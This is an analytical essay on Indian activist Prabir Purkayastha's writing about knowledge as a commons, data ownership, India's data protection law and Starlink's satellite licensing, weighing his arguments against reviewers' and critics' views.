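# Prabir Purkayastha on digital sovereignty, India and technology policy in the Global South

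## Who is Purkayastha, and what does he take from the people's science movement?

Prabir Purkayastha is an Indian engineer, journalist and left-wing activist who writes about who owns technology and who learns to make it. He worked in the power, telecom and software industries, according to the biography that accompanies his memoir, *Keeping Up the Good Fight*, and was a founding member of the Delhi Science Forum, a group of scientists and engineers that campaigns on science policy. In 2009 he launched the news site NewsClick. He also writes columns for *People's Democracy*, the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), and co-wrote *Enron Blowout*, a book about the US energy company, with the historian Vijay Prashad.

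Indira Gandhi's government jailed Purkayastha during the Emergency of 1975–77, when it suspended civil liberties. Harsh Mander dwells on this period in his review of the memoir. Delhi police arrested Purkayastha again in October 2023 under the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act (UAPA), an anti-terror law. They alleged that foreign money sent through NewsClick was used to destabilise the country, which the site denies. The Supreme Court voided the arrest in May 2024 because the police had not given him the grounds in writing. ThePrint reported in *How EOW and ED cases against NewsClick and Prabir Purkayastha collapsed* (2026) that the case was still pending in June 2026, with a charge sheet filed and no new findings.

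Purkayastha's recent writing is largely about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to decide how to run the data, networks, software and computing it relies on. He draws on an older Indian policy aim, self-reliance, which means being able to design and make key technologies at home. A self-reliant country can still import its telephone exchanges, but it could build them if the supplier refused to sell. He also draws on free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, though a seller may charge for a copy. He worked out many of these ideas in earlier work on power plants, telephones and medicines, and now applies them to Indians' data, the satellite internet company Starlink and AI models such as China's DeepSeek.

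### How a science movement came to technology policy

The people's science movement consists of Indian voluntary groups, active since the 1960s, that spread scientific knowledge and campaign on science and technology policy. The best known is the Kerala Sasthra Sahithya Parishath (KSSP), which adopted the slogan "Science for Social Revolution" in 1974. In 1988, 26 such groups formed a national body, the All India People's Science Network (AIPSN). It has since grown to about 40 groups with roughly half a million members in total. They include scientists, schoolteachers, bank and post office workers, students and housewives. The network accepts no foreign funding.

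AIPSN's *Science for Social Revolution* (2023), a collection of the movement's texts, gives the KSSP's aims. Some are what one would expect of a left-wing popular science society, such as spreading a scientific attitude and mobilising people against abuses of science. Purkayastha has focused on another aim, agitating for national self-reliance in science and technology.

India's independence movement looked to science and technology early on, which gave them an anti-imperialist meaning that they did not have in Britain or the United States, as Jamhoor's *The Radical Foundation of Indian Technoscience* recounts. Particular disputes then drew in the people's science groups. The KSSP took part in the dispute over a dam planned for Silent Valley, a Kerala forest. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, the movement's members worked on the survivors' health and rehabilitation.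 Teaching people how a pesticide plant works leads fairly quickly to the question of who decided to put it there. A working group on patent law followed the international negotiations over what became the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property.

The movement thought highly of science itself throughout. Its writers hold that a technique that raises production must rest on knowledge that is at least partly true, and they blame the harm on profit and elite control. Purkayastha shares that outlook. In the introduction to his main book on the subject, which the economist Venkatesh Athreya quotes in his Frontline review, he writes that love of science and technology led him into both the people's science movement and the free software movement.

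### The argument of *Knowledge as Commons*

That book is *Knowledge as Commons*, which LeftWord published in Delhi in 2023 and Monthly Review Press in the United States in 2024. It collects eleven essays written at different times, so the reader has to piece together the argument from them.

Purkayastha begins by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Science aims to know nature, while technology aims to build an artefact that does a specified job, and changes nature in the process. He objects to treating technology as "applied science", a theme he had already taken up in a 2002 essay, *Restoring Conceptual Independence to Technology*. The reviewer for The Wire explains that the difference matters to Purkayastha because engineers often have to make something work before anyone fully understands it, and what they find out can lead scientists to revise their theories. Thermodynamics rules out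 some turbines, for example, but its equations aren't enough to design one that works.

Unlike land and water, both kinds of knowledge are what economists call non-rival, meaning that use does not deplete them. Too many cows will ruin a pasture, but a formula works just as well after a million people have used it. In *Is Intellectual Property Turning into a Knowledge Monopoly?* (2023), an excerpt from the book, Purkayastha complains that under capitalism companies dump waste in the air and the oceans as if these were limitless, then demand monopoly rights over knowledge as if it were scarce. He wants knowledge to be a commons that anyone may use and add to and no one may fence off.

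Purkayastha treats patents on publicly funded research as enclosure, the turning of common property into private property, as English landowners did with common land. A patent gives its holder the sole right to exploit an invention for a set number of years, and he grants that patents once served the public. Inventors used to die without revealing their secrets, or guilds kept them hidden, and the promise of a temporary monopoly persuaded them to publish. Kevin Crane, who reviewed the book for the British socialist site Counterfire, enjoyed this history, including the struggle between Cornish miners and the holders of steam engine patents. Purkayastha objects to what followed once invention moved from the workshop to the publicly funded laboratory. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities and companies to patent the results of research that the federal government had paid for. Taxpayers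 then pay a monopoly price for drugs whose research they funded. TRIPS spread strong patent rules to countries such as India, which had earlier refused to grant product patents on medicines. Another excerpt, *Knowledge Production in Neo Liberal Times*, describes how universities came to count patents and consultancies as output, much as a business would.

The usual defence of patents is that knowledge is expensive to discover and cheap to copy, so someone has to pay for the discovery. The reply, according to The Wire, is that there is little evidence that innovation needs patents, and that public money paid for much of the science behind COVID-19 vaccines and AIDS drugs. The second point is stronger, because if taxpayers have already carried the risk, a monopoly price is hard to justify as a reward for it. But drug companies also pay for clinical trials and factories, which would need another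 source of funding without drug patents.

The argument ends with national policy. If technology is a form of knowledge in its own right, and engineers acquire much of it by building things, then a country that only buys finished equipment does not learn to make it. Purkayastha examines India's record in electricity, fertiliser, telecom and medicines. According to Athreya, he contrasts the rich capitalist countries, which withheld technology from newly independent states, with the socialist countries, which were willing to share it.

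Telecom is the cautionary example. India struggled to extend an analogue telephone network across the country and, at American urging, let in private operators to move to digital networks faster. In Crane's summary, the state lost income it could have reinvested and a chance to build its own technical skill. Among foreign companies, Chinese and Korean ones gained most, and their governments had ignored American advice on how to modernise.

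The second comparison is with Pakistan, where, on this account, the elites let the United States advise them and made no comparable effort to build an independent scientific establishment. Crane finds the contrast useful, as does Renato Flores in *The Dilemmas of the Scientific Left*, a much more critical review for the magazine *Science for the People*. The contrast is suggestive, but India and Pakistan differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how much technology policy contributed.

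### Are the machines themselves to blame?

Purkayastha sees technology as a capacity that poor countries have to win and then share, but others around the same movements doubt that large-scale technology is worth pursuing.

In *Alternatives for India* (1981), a report on a workshop of researchers and activists, Jayanta Bandyopadhyay and Vandana Shiva gave an early and sharp version of the doubt. Both were then at the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore. They traced the trouble with Indian science to its content, rather than to the usual explanation of too little money and poor management. They argued that this content had developed in other cultures and environments, and that Indian elites were wrong to think it universal. They considered it irrelevant that Newton's laws hold in India too, since apples fall everywhere and acupuncture can cure an Englishman. In their view, cultures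 differ in the standard by which practitioners accept a piece of knowledge as sound.

Their best evidence comes from India's fishing industry. The Indian government, working with the World Bank and others, introduced mechanised fishing to improve the lives of 6.5 million people in fishing communities. Within a few years, they write, the share of the catch from traditional methods fell from 84 percent to 7 percent. The fish went into cold storage and cans for richer buyers at home and abroad, and many fishing families could no longer afford fish.

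Rashid Shaikh, a molecular biologist whose commentary ran alongside the essay, described the alternative that many scientists then favoured, "appropriate technology", which meant small, decentralised, labour-intensive equipment that local people could master and repair. Indira Gandhi's government dismissed it as a Western diversion. *Knowledge Swaraj*, a manifesto that the Knowledge in Civil Society network issued in 2011, draws on Mohandas Gandhi's writing on self-rule (*swaraj*) and argues for plural forms of knowledge and for "cognitive justice" between them.

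Purkayastha's side has a good reply on genetically modified crops. In a 2010 article, he and Satyajit Rath separated the dispute over whether the technique is inherently dangerous from the dispute over who owns it, which campaigners tend to run together. India's farmers' commission had wanted crops that tolerate drought and salt, but Monsanto and other companies put most of their money into plants that survive weedkiller or resist pests. Those traits lose their value as weeds and insects adapt, and by then the company has a new seed to sell. Under public ownership, the same technique could have been used to develop drought-tolerant crops.

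This works less well for trawlers. A publicly owned trawler scrapes the seabed just as a private one does, and it needs just as few fishermen. Ownership explains a lot about which technologies companies develop, but some of the damage comes from the machine itself.

According to Shaikh's commentary, Indian laboratories developed 1,923 industrial processes between 1953 and 1975, but industry was using only 254 of them in 1975, about one in eight. The government sometimes imported technology even where Indians already had the know-how, as with fertiliser plants. Purkayastha could take this as support, since it shows how far a laboratory result is from a working technology. But it is a problem for anyone who treats the decades after independence as a model, because the state was promoting self-reliance at the time. Purkayastha's colleague D. Raghunandan observed in Seminar's *Technology for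 rural industrialization* (2014) that the Indian debate had mostly been about the role of the state and organised industry, and had almost entirely neglected technology for rural industry.

### What the reviewers dispute

Athreya's review is wholly favourable. Crane liked the material but thought the book needed an editor. He found it a loose compendium with far too much detail on telecom and drugs, and says some of its examples from European history are wrong. He does not specify which, but they support the argument that science and craft both suffer when society keeps them apart. The argument's Indian example, in which caste separated educated people from craft workers, does not depend on them.

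Flores accepts the account of enclosure and recommends the essays on how science and technology relate. His main disappointment is that Purkayastha doesn't describe what a "people's science" would look like and falls back on the self-reliance of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, in which the state shelters Indian companies until they can compete as Japanese and South Korean ones do. The book does offer some general directions. Purkayastha calls on scientists to organise for a more democratic say over research and to involve the public in that struggle, and he presents free software as a model for large cooperative projects. Flores points out that governments still fund a great deal of research and that panels of scientists already help to allocate the money, so a reformer ought to say what should change. He also found almost nothing on how the people's science movement works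 day to day, although its projects, from small hydroelectric plants to group enterprises for village producers, are worth describing.

He also points out that Purkayastha calls science "objective, dispassionate and natural" in one place and historically produced in another. Purkayastha has a fairly strong defence, since one can hold both views at once. As The Wire's reviewer reads the book, scientific laws describe a reality that does not depend on anyone's politics, while funding and social need decide which questions scientists pursue. Purkayastha cites Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics with the state's backing, as a warning against classifying theories as bourgeois or proletarian. Purkayastha writes that mass and energy "may have little to do with ideology".

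Purkayastha's position on technology is harder to defend. Flores quotes a passage in which he says that social choices enter only after "the major shaping of technology" and affect an artefact's appearance more than its function. Flores offers the use of computers for mass surveillance as a counterexample. Purkayastha's own account of Monsanto's seeds is an even better one, because the pursuit of profit determined what the seed was for.

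Purkayastha and Flores partly address different questions about the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s. Purkayastha praises its early phase because the science was in the public domain and farmers paid nothing to use it, unlike today's patented seeds. Flores replies that the aim was always to keep poor countries politically stable so that Western companies could go on exploiting them. That is a claim about motive, and it could be true even if the seeds were free of patents. Bandyopadhyay and Shiva had made the more damaging point in 1981 that farmers who switched to the new varieties could no longer save their own seed and had to buy chemical fertiliser, so the switch cost them money even without royalties.

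Flores ends by arguing that communist parties in the Global South can either ally with national capitalists to pursue self-reliance or lead a weaker coalition against both those capitalists and imperialism. He thinks Purkayastha has chosen the alliance, and calls that choice respectable. But it strains the book's two main ideas, because a patent restricts access to knowledge whether it is held in Mumbai or New Jersey, and an Indian company that has grown under state protection will have good reason to want one.

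## Who should control Indian data, in his view?

Purkayastha wants data, like knowledge, to be a commons. He reached this view through a wider account of how digital monopolies grow, which he set out in *Global Capital, Digital Monopolies and New Forms of Enclosure*, a June 2019 essay for *People's Democracy*. Digital monopolies are companies that dominate a market through their control of a platform, network or body of data.

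### Why "the new oil" is too narrow

The World Economic Forum popularised the idea that data is the new oil, and Purkayastha admits that people on the left, himself included, adopted it too. The idea fits Google and Facebook fairly well. They give their services away, collect personal information, group users by interest and sell advertisers access to those groups. But Microsoft and Apple grew large by selling software and devices, and they were still among the world's biggest companies in 2019. Uber and Airbnb don't fit either, because they make money from other people's cars and homes.

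Purkayastha attributes the growth of all these companies to two technical trends. More devices keep connecting to the internet, from mainframes to phones to household gadgets, and the devices keep getting faster. He says computing speed doubles roughly every 18 months and connectivity takes slightly longer to double. He calls these "power laws", though doubling at fixed intervals is exponential growth. He expects digital monopolies to keep spreading into new parts of the economy as long as both trends continue. But faster devices and more connections also help a monopolist's rivals, so they cannot explain why one company ends up with most of a market.

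Purkayastha argues that technology companies have each enclosed something different. IBM bundled software with its mainframes and saw little value in the software alone. The personal computer made software a product, and Microsoft used its copyright on the operating system to dominate word processors and spreadsheets as well. Apple owns designs and patents but no factories. Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone, received about $8.50 of the phone's $237.50 factory cost. Google and Facebook enclosed user data, which nobody had traded before. Uber and Airbnb, in his view, enclose personal property and turn its owners into "glorified serfs".

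The word only loosely fits the Uber example, because a driver's car was never common land and the driver still owns it after signing up. Uber controls the driver's access to passengers, which is closer to his account of Amazon. Amazon sells from its own warehouses but also sells goods that other traders store, so it has power over both suppliers and shoppers, as the supermarket chain Walmart does.

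Apple is also his model for how digital companies might take over manufacturing. If Google supplies the maps and the driving software, carmakers could end up like Foxconn, assembling a product whose profits go elsewhere. With 3-D printing and flexible factories, whoever owns a design might displace whoever owns the plant. Purkayastha poses these as questions and offers no evidence that carmakers were already losing out. He suggests looking next at the venture and finance capital that funded one platform after another. In ALAI's 2019 version of the essay, for a Latin American magazine, he adds that capital will use whatever it needs to create a monopoly. If he is right, even an excellent privacy law would leave much of the digital economy untouched, including Apple's patents and Amazon's hold over its sellers.

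### Data as a commons

Purkayastha argued for common data at more length in a column for DNA India. The byline identifies the author only as president of the Free Software Movement of India, which lists Purkayastha as its president. His own site, NewsClick, published a longer version with much the same wording, *The Discontents of the Data Universe*.

Purkayastha doubts that data is property, so he objects to both of the usual answers about who owns it, the company that collects it or the individual it describes. He gives two reasons. First, the most useful data concerns people's dealings with one another, more than their age or sex, and a friendship does not belong to either friend alone. Second, much other data comes from sensors and cameras, and he assigns it to towns and other collectives. Neither reason quite shows that data is a commons, since two friends could own a record jointly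 and sensor data owned by a town is still property.

In the NewsClick version, he also criticises two American authors, Shoshana Zuboff and Tim Wu, for not considering an alternative to private property. Zuboff coined "surveillance capitalism" for the business of predicting and changing people's behaviour, and Wu writes about the trade in attention. Both treat the digital monopolies as capitalism gone wrong, and Wu would break them up, as the US government once broke up the oil monopolies.

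He doesn't always keep to his own position. In *New Data Protection Bill*, a December 2019 column, he complains that the government's bill fails to recognise "that we as citizens own our data". Six months earlier he had written that neither companies nor individuals could privatise it. The two statements are compatible if "we" means the public as a whole, and he does fault the bill in the same column for ignoring community rights. But a reader could easily take the phrase as a demand for individual ownership. Anirudh Burman of the think tank Carnegie India came closer to wanting that, and in *The Draft Personal Data Protection Bill is Flawed* (2019) he attacked the same bill for diluting property rights in data. Both men thought the bill strengthened the state without protecting privacy.

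### An illustration: a city's bus and traffic records

Purkayastha gives traffic patterns as an example of data that a community creates. His example can be illustrated with an imaginary city where passengers pay with a smart card that records where and when they board. Each bus reports its position, cameras count vehicles at junctions, and a taxi app logs its own trips.

Individual consent can settle many questions about passenger data. A passenger can refuse to let the bus company link her card to her name or pass her journeys to an advertiser, and she can ask it to correct a mistake. But if 400 people board at one stop between eight and nine in the morning and she withdraws her record, the company will count 399 and plan the same service. Other data, such as a bus's position, isn't about any passenger, so no passenger can consent to its use. The people with the most at stake may be those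 who walk because no bus comes near them, and they are not in the records.

If the records are private property, the companies decide how to use them. The taxi company could sell its logs to the city, or keep them and send cars where the buses run late. If the records are state property, officials could use them to redraw bus routes, license them to a favoured company or give them to the police. In *Data Privacy Bill*, a column that Janata Weekly reprinted, Purkayastha reports that one official, the chief medical officer of Kulgam in Jammu and Kashmir, did give the local police data on users of Aarogya Setu, the government's COVID-19 app.

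If the records were common property, the residents would make the rules for them. They might publish every bus's position and delay, keep individual journeys private and require the taxi company to share its counts. Somebody would still have to draft those rules, hear complaints and refuse the police access.

### What Indian law settles

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 deals mainly with issues that consent can settle. It requires companies and public bodies that handle personal data to give notice and obtain consent, according to Global Voices. The law went through several drafts. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in the 2017 *Puttaswamy* case, and a committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna proposed a bill the next year. The government introduced its own version in December 2019, withdrew it in August 2022 and started again.

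Purkayastha objected at each stage, mostly to the powers the government kept for itself. The 2019 bill let government secretaries choose the data regulator, a process in which Srikrishna's draft had included outsiders such as the Chief Justice. The 2022 bill cut 98 sections to 30, and at least 12 of the 30 left matters for the government to decide later. It also required citizens to give correct details about themselves, which he feared would prevent women who face abuse online from using pseudonyms. His column on that bill appears in Janata Weekly's *Civil Society Members Write to MPs Regarding Proposed Data Protection Bill* (2022), alongside a letter from retired judges and activists with similar complaints about the regulator.

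In *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* (2026), he criticises the 2025 rules under the Act for letting the government ask any digital platform for data on any user. Citizens must wait 18 months, until about mid-2027, for protections such as the right to correct or delete wrong data. The Data Protection Board can hear complaints and impose fines, but it cannot make rules and has no budget of its own. Journalists have lost an exemption that earlier drafts gave them, and officials can now cite privacy to refuse requests under the Right to Information Act. Gayatri Malhotra, a lawyer at the Internet Freedom Foundation, had raised the same concerns about surveillance and access to information in *India's new data protection law* (2023).

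Purkayastha hardly mentions the commons in these later columns. He asks instead for familiar liberal legal safeguards, such as judicial review, an independent regulator and the *Puttaswamy* test that any intrusion be necessary and proportionate. Jailed during the Emergency, he recalls how Niren De argued in court for the government that citizens had a right to liberty but could not enforce it. He sees the same reasoning in a right to privacy that does not bind the security agencies.

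Purkayastha has both defended and criticised data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. He defended it in *The Strange Spectacle of WTO Negotiations being Launched in WEF, Davos* (2019), when the United States, the European Union and others opened talks on digital trade. American companies wanted to keep Indians' data outside India's reach, and he points out that Google and Facebook already claimed Indian law did not apply to them when they did not want to hand something over. He calls control of data flows "digital colonialism" and compares it with Britain's command of the seas. But he grants that localisation has a "flip side", because a government that can demand any data is a danger to its own citizens. In December 2019 he wrote that officials had "dressed up" localisation as a matter of sovereignty when surveillance had always been one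 of its purposes.

The government then retreated from requiring local storage. The 2019 bill required it for sensitive data and for any data the government designated critical. The 2022 bill dropped both requirements, and the 2023 bill let companies send data abroad except to countries on a government blocklist. Purkayastha blamed foreign capital, noting that Visa, Google and Facebook had objected to the earlier provisions. Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies, or ISAS, attributes an earlier relaxation to American pressure. Purkayastha complains in his 2026 column that the rules leave the question open, which makes it harder for Indians to enforce their rights against Google and Meta.

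That is a fair point about jurisdiction, but to enforce a right, a user also needs a regulator that will take up her case, and Purkayastha thinks the Board is too weak for that. The police need only have the data stored in India. On his own account of the law, then, localisation would help the state more than the user until the government built a stronger regulator. The official case for localisation was never mainly about protecting users anyway. A critique in Deccan Herald found that Srikrishna's committee had relied almost entirely on the needs of domestic industry and law enforcement.

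### Who would govern the commons?

Anja Kovacs and Nayantara Ranganathan of the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research and advocacy group, think the state and Indian companies benefit most from data sovereignty. In *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, they describe how the telecom company Reliance Jio campaigned against "data colonisation" while it collected and analysed its own customers' data. Its parent group owned data centres, which would gain business if data had to be stored in India. Jio also wanted Indian law enforcement to have full access to users' data, including decryption keys.

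Kushang Mishra uses government documents to make a similar argument in *Data as a national asset* (2024). In its Economic Survey for 2018–19, the finance ministry called data a public good and saw no reason to stop private companies from using it for profit. Mishra argues that the state objects to foreign companies exploiting Indians' data but has little objection to Indian companies doing so. The line between foreign and Indian companies is also blurred, since Meta owns part of Reliance.

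Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Purkayastha, because he makes it himself. In the DNA column he accuses Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, of wanting Indians' data for private gain, with help from identity systems built with public money. He asks whether anyone is collecting data for the public good, a test that Indian and American monopolies both fail.

Kovacs and Ranganathan's argument about the commons is harder for Purkayastha to answer. The government's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 also called data a "societal commons", but it then described data as a national asset that the government holds in trust, like a mine, and can grant others rights to. The drafters used the idea of a commons to weaken everybody else's claim to ownership and then asserted the state's. Purkayastha wrote his essay in the same year with opposite aims, but he doesn't define the community any more than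 the drafters did.

Kovacs and Ranganathan add that commons in India have long excluded people, as when a village keeps lower castes from using a drinking well. They view Māori and other indigenous data networks more favorably because these begin by deciding who belongs to the community. Deciding that would be difficult in a city of several million, where bus passengers and taxi drivers want different things from the same records.

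Free software avoids most of this, because copying the code leaves nobody worse off. Records of someone's journeys are just as easy to copy, but a stranger could use them to learn when she leaves home. Opening all the records would also favour Google, which can do far more with them than a municipal bus company can. A data commons therefore has to restrict access, and Purkayastha doesn't say in his essays on data who would do this. His privacy columns discuss some of the safeguards it would need: outsiders on the appointments panel, a regulator with its own powers, and courts that test each intrusion. He could apply these to community data as well as personal data, but he hasn't done so.

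Vivek Parat, writing in the same party weekly, is more definite. In *The Dark Age of Data Imperialism* (2025), he also rejects the comparison with oil, but his reason is that oil is used up, while data, like fertile soil, yields something new each time. He regards the attention people give to platforms as unpaid labour that trains AI models, whereas Purkayastha's 2019 essay mostly describes property being taken. Parat wants governments to recognise data as "social property", tax companies that profit from it, and spend the money on welfare and publicly owned platforms built with free software. He also wants developing countries to negotiate common rules through the United Nations.

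His programme would raise money by taxing data and would put the platforms under public ownership. But the tax would let companies keep collecting data, and public ownership would give the records to the government that Purkayastha accuses of building a surveillance state. Parat worries that American law could reach Indian data held on American companies' servers, but does not discuss what Indian officials might do with that data.

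## Why does he oppose dependence on US technology companies, and what public alternative does he offer?

Purkayastha objects both to the data American technology companies collect and to Indians depending on services that a company abroad can turn off. In March 2025, India's two largest telecom companies, Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel, agreed with Elon Musk's SpaceX to offer its satellite internet service, Starlink.

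In *Musk Enters India’s Telecom Market*, Purkayastha (2025) argued that whoever controls the satellite feed controls the service, no matter who owns shares in the Indian companies that sell it. He thought the deals would entrench a duopoly, and that the government was about to give Starlink spectrum without the auction that a public resource requires. He also suspected that India was trying to placate Donald Trump, and expected this to invite further demands.

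Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that governments assign to telecom and satellite operators, because two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other. Older satellite internet comes from geostationary satellites, which orbit in time with the Earth's rotation and so stay above one spot. Starlink's satellites fly about sixty times closer. This shortens the delay, but each satellite covers a small area and soon passes out of view, so the service needs thousands of them to hand customers from one to the next. Starlink had a little over 7,000 in orbit when Purkayastha wrote and roughly 11,000 by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *26/11 attack and strict satellite rules* (2026).

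### Who can switch it off?

Patel (2026), in *Musk's outbursts explained*, describes four parts of Starlink: the satellites, the customer's dish, the gateways that connect satellites to the ordinary internet, and the software in SpaceX's operations centres. The software authenticates every dish and controls which areas get service. An Indian licence gives the government some control over the equipment in India, but not over the satellites or the software. Even if Jio owned every dish and gateway in the country, it could not connect any customers without SpaceX.

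*Starlink and Risks for India* (Rao, Ramanathan and Das, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reaches much the same conclusion without Purkayastha's anti-imperialism. It warns that Starlink might stop working when India needs it, or stay on when the government wants it off. Musk reportedly restricted Ukraine's access several times during the war with Russia, and refused a request to turn the service on near Crimea. In Iran, protesters used smuggled terminals after the authorities cut the internet in January 2026. A board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecoms, noted that Starlink had disabled large numbers of terminals in other countries but not in Iran.

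In May 2025, India imposed strict conditions requiring all traffic to pass through Indian gateways and the operator to cut off people or areas when the authorities order it to. But Rao and colleagues point out that inspectors on the ground cannot reliably tell whether data has travelled between satellites before reaching an Indian gateway. Other conditions depend on the company's written promises. If SpaceX withdrew service during a war, India could revoke its licence afterwards, but that would not restore the connection.

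A village that loses its only connection in a flood is clearly worse off. A government that cannot shut down the internet also loses some control, but the Iranian protesters benefited from that. Purkayastha doesn't discuss shutdowns in the column, but his objections to state surveillance give him a reason to treat the two cases differently, since only the village's loss is clearly a loss to the public.

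The Takshashila paper also recommends favouring satellite companies in which Indians hold equity. This need not contradict Purkayastha's view that shareholdings don't matter, since he was writing about any stake Starlink might take in its Indian distributors. An Indian stake in the company that runs the satellites matters more, because its shareholders may influence who gets cut off. Airtel's parent group backs one such company, Eutelsat OneWeb, while Jio works with SES of Luxembourg. Both satellite companies are European, so on Purkayastha's principle they too could cut off service from outside India. He asks what they pay for spectrum, but questions only Starlink's control.

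The Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy depended on Microsoft for email and other services, which Microsoft suspended in July 2025 after the European Union sanctioned the refiner that month. Russia's Rosneft owns nearly half of Nayara. Microsoft suspended the services even though Nayara had paid for its licences and India does not recognise the EU's sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

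The Nayara case supports the argument about control, because owning a refinery in Gujarat gave the company no control over Microsoft's servers. It fits less well with Purkayastha's focus on Washington, because an American company was applying European sanctions to an Indian customer. Nayara also had options that a Starlink customer might lack. It turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email, and Microsoft has a large business in India that is subject to Indian courts. A remote clinic with one satellite dish can't change supplier so easily, and a court in Delhi can't make a satellite transmit.

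### How much of the market is at stake?

By Purkayastha's figures, Jio had 40.4 percent of telecom subscribers, Airtel 33.5 percent, Vodafone Idea 18.0 percent and the state-owned BSNL 8.0 percent. Jio and Airtel together had 73.9 percent, or about 850 million subscribers, which is a duopoly by most standards. But the figures cover the whole telecom market, which runs overwhelmingly on towers and cables, so they do not measure dependence on satellites. Starlink did not yet have a licence to serve customers in India.

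Even if Starlink succeeds, it would supply only a small share of connections in cities. One satellite constellation could supply 10,000 to 20,000 connections in an area like Delhi, which needs 5 million, according to The Pioneer's *DCC approves TRAI’s satcom spectrum recommendations* (2026). Purkayastha's claim that control of the feed means control of India's telecom services is therefore too broad, though it holds for places and emergencies where nothing else works.

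He had good reason to ask why Jio and Airtel changed their positions so suddenly, since Jio had wanted an auction and Airtel a shorter licence than SpaceX asked for. But his fear of a united front has not come true so far. In May 2025, two months after the deals, the mobile operators' association complained that the regulator's proposed fees for satellite companies were too low. Jio's satellite company and OneWeb obtained their own permissions to offer a service. Kumar (2026), in *Starlink row*, reported that in October 2026 Musk blamed Reliance's Mukesh Ambani for the delay to Starlink and accused "oligarchs" of blocking it. The government called the accusation baseless. If Musk is right, the larger threat to competition is an incumbent keeping Starlink out.

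### Does the law require an auction?

Purkayastha relies on the 2G case, in which the Supreme Court in 2012 cancelled mobile spectrum licences that the telecom minister, A. Raja, had issued in 2008 on a first-come, first-served basis. The court held that spectrum is a scarce natural resource that the state should allocate by open auction. In May 2024 a court registrar refused to accept the government's request to clarify that judgment, so no judge ruled on whether satellites could be an exception. Purkayastha overstates this when he says the court turned down an attempt to allocate spectrum without an auction.

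Parliament had already exempted 19 categories of use from the requirement that the government auction spectrum, under section 4 of *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023). The exemptions include satellite phone services and small-dish satellite networks, and Starlink's licence covers both. Purkayastha does not mention the Act in his column.

However, the government had not brought that section into force. It held back the provisions on administrative allocation when it activated other parts of the Act, according to telecomlive's *Some Telecom Act 2023 sections to come into force from June 26* (2024). The official text of 24 June 2026 still did not list section 4 among those in force. So in March 2025 he could fairly cite the 2012 judgment, but not as proof that Indian law would continue to require an auction. A future court could also review the exemption, since the judges in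 the 2G case relied partly on the constitution's guarantee of equality.

The government has kept to its plan. In May 2025 the regulator, TRAI, recommended that satellite companies receive spectrum for five years, with a possible two-year extension, and pay 4 percent of their adjusted revenue each year. The telecom department's top committee approved most of this in September 2026, according to The Pioneer, though officials favoured 5 percent. The Cabinet was to decide next. These terms partly answer Purkayastha's question of how the government would set a price without competing bids, although a regulator can only estimate what a rival would have paid.

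An auction would have drawbacks too. Airtel (2023) told the regulator that several satellite operators can use the same frequencies, whereas an auction normally sells exclusive use of a band. Brazil, Mexico, the United States and Saudi Arabia tried competitive allocation, and many respondents to TRAI's consultation said that only Saudi Arabia had kept it. Outlook Business' *Modi's Vision For Equitable Digital India Involves Choosing Between Musk And Ambani* counted 47 of 64 initial responses against auctions and 14 in favour. The count is weak evidence because many respondents had money at stake, but Airtel's technical point is stronger.

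An auction could work against Purkayastha's other aims. The companies best able to win one are SpaceX, Jio and Airtel, the three he fears will dominate the market. A winner would also expect to keep its spectrum for many years, while a five-year assignment lets India reconsider sooner. Auctions make it harder for ministers to favour their friends, but they don't prevent monopoly or foreign control.

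### Are orbits unregulated?

Purkayastha also writes that no regulation or international agreement governs how much of orbital space a country or company can take, but there are some rules. Under the ITU's Radio Regulations, a country must register the orbits and frequencies its operators plan to use, and coordinate them with countries that registered earlier to avoid interference. An operator planning a huge constellation must launch it in stages or lose the rights to the part it hasn't launched. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids states from claiming any part of space as their territory.

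But none of these rules limits how many satellites one company may put in low orbit, and those who register early have priority. The ITU reserves capacity for every country for some geostationary services, but not in low orbit. Purkayastha's complaint about "might-is-right" is therefore fair when applied to how orbit is shared, though he is mistaken that there are no international rules. Enforcement is also weak. The ITU board could express "grave concern" about Starlink in Iran, but it could not switch off a terminal.

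### Did the concession work?

Purkayastha cites Trump's claims on Greenland and on Ukraine's minerals, and American pressure over the Panama Canal, to show how Washington responds to concessions. He expects a declining power to become less reasonable. The evidence from India is harder to interpret because many other factors were involved. The government licensed Starlink in June 2025, and in August the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. The licence clearly didn't earn India much goodwill that summer, and Starlink gained little from it because the company still couldn't sell connections.

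On 4 December 2026 Starlink announced that it had accepted every security condition and was still waiting for spectrum and the remaining approvals, as reported in IANS's *Starlink says it has met security conditions, awaits final India approval* (2026). It has built gateways and opened offices in three cities. The company says it demonstrated its compliance to more than 30 officials in October 2025 and has heard of no outstanding requirement since, according to Open Magazine's *Starlink Says It Has Met India’s Security Requirements* (2026). The Home Ministry makes the final decision on security. India's space regulator has cleared only the 4,408 satellites of Starlink's first generation. In January 2026 it rejected a newer system that can connect directly to mobile phones.

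Starlink also insists that unauthorised terminals have never worked in India, but Rao and colleagues doubt it. Security forces found Starlink equipment with a militant group in Manipur in December 2024, and the terminals may have worked near the Myanmar border because Starlink's location limits are imprecise. When officials asked for details of devices that smugglers had used around the Andaman Islands, the company told them to go through American law enforcement or international channels. This response lends some support to Purkayastha's point about jurisdiction.

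### The case for satellites, and for a public network

The government's case for Starlink is that satellites can serve remote and mountainous regions where fibre and microwave links are difficult to build. The Department of Telecommunications made this argument in *Global Mobile Personal Communication by Satellite (GMPCS)* (2025), an answer to Parliament. The licence also obliges Starlink to serve any applicant in its area without discrimination. Satellites are also useful after a cyclone or earthquake, when towers on the ground may be down.

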